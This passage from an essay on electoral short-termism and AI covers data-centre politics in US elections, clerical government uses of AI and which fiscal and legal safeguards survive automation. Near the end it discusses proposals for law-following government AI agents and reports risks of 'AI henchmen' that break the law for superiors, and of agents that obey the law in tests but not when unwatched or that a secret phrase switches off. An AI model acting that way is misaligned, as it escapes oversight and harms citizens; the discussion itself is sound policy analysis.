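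Some politicians changed their positions as the election approached. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in September he told regulators to stop issuing permits for data centres until the state had audited its electricity grid. Gina Hinojosa, his opponent, called this an "election year pause". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an advocacy group found the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott lost by 57 per cent to 41. In Wisconsin the Democrat David Crowley dropped his opposition to a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won.

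Elections also removed some of the industry's supporters. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of Utah's senate, had championed an AI campus that could use up to 9 gigawatts of power. He lost his Republican primary in June by 43 per cent to 34. Each of these races involved other issues, but together they show politicians responding to voters on AI and sometimes losing office over it, which is evidence against the idea that electoral pressure has already begun to fade.

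Short-term electoral pressure here worked against building AI quickly, because voters objected to costs they could already see. American electricity prices have risen by about 10 per cent since early 2024, and many voters blame data centres. Associated Press' *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) lists other causes, including work to modernise the grid and protect it from storms and wildfires. A mayor who strengthens the power lines might therefore raise bills, and voters might blame a nearby data centre.

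President Trump has backed the industry and opposed regulation, but Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who wanted a federal moratorium on data centres. Candidates can promise voters some relief from rising bills by supporting a moratorium, or investment by opposing one, without saying how AI should develop over the next thirty years. Some campaigners believe that data centres stand for deeper fears about lost jobs or the power of a few companies, but the winners' proposals mostly concerned electricity, water, tax breaks and permission to build.

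### What governments do with AI so far

No public evidence shows a government using AI to time a policy for an election, or to choose policies by the votes they would win. The known uses are mostly clerical. British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government says the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and New Zealand has tested it for writing first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

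Some uses of AI are closer to government decisions. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that officials use AI to summarise ministers' briefings and that a British act of parliament contains text from a language model. The Bank of England also uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. These examples don't show that AI has made British policy more short-term.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that governments aren't doing it. Dunn says British officials chose not to publicise the AI-written text in the act, and a minister who had used AI to find the best month for hiding a tax rise would have much more reason to keep quiet. Local budgets may be a better source of evidence than ministers' disclosures. Towns adopt AI tools at different times and often vote in different years, so researchers could check whether pre-election spending changes after a town adopts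 them.

### Which safeguards would carry over

Limits on what a government may do should still hold when AI does more of its work. A deficit limit applies to a budget whether a person or an AI drafts it. A president with excellent AI still cannot set interest rates if the central bank is independent. Canada's large provinces would keep their power to block a pension reform.

Limits that work because getting round them takes time and effort are more vulnerable. Colombian officials already rush to sign direct contracts before the pre-election ban begins. If AI prepared the paperwork, they might sign most of the year's contracts in the fortnight before the ban. A system that can read every law and regulation might also find many more ways round a fiscal rule than Italian towns did. A fiscal council could use AI to spot these workarounds, but only if it had the government's data and equally capable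 systems.

Governments also depend on officials who can object, delay or refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want to preserve some of this ability in AI agents, which they define as systems that perform computer-based tasks as well as human experts. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply the idea to government and warn against "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their superiors and willing to break the law for them. Such agents could select a president's opponents for tax audits without leaving any record of the decision. The threat of prison, which might deter an official, would not deter them.

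An alternative is to train government AI agents to refuse actions that break a core set of laws, including the constitution and criminal law. The law now places duties on people, so it would first have to treat AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Congress could then fund government AI agents only on condition that they follow the law, and an agency would have to prove that its agents do so in a specified test before using them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people acting for someone else must still obey the law.

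O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge serious gaps. An agent might follow the law in tests and break it when nobody is watching, or respond to a secret phrase that turns the restriction off. Lawyers would have to decide which laws count and what an agent should do when the law is unclear. A president might also claim that he alone interprets the law for the executive branch.

Even if all this worked, it would not prevent most electoral short-termism, because most of it is legal. Congress and Nixon broke no law with the pension cheques of 1972, and a mayor breaks none by building roads in an election year while neglecting the pipes beneath them. An AI system that follows the law would help officials do both.

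An AI agent could make a difference where a country already has legal limits. Under Colombia's ban, an agent that refused to sign a forbidden contract would be harder to pressure than an official who wanted to keep his job. But it would still sign as many contracts as it was asked to the day before the ban began. If politicians lifted a restriction, as Colombia's Congress did for the 2022 elections, the agent would probably sign whatever the new law allowed.
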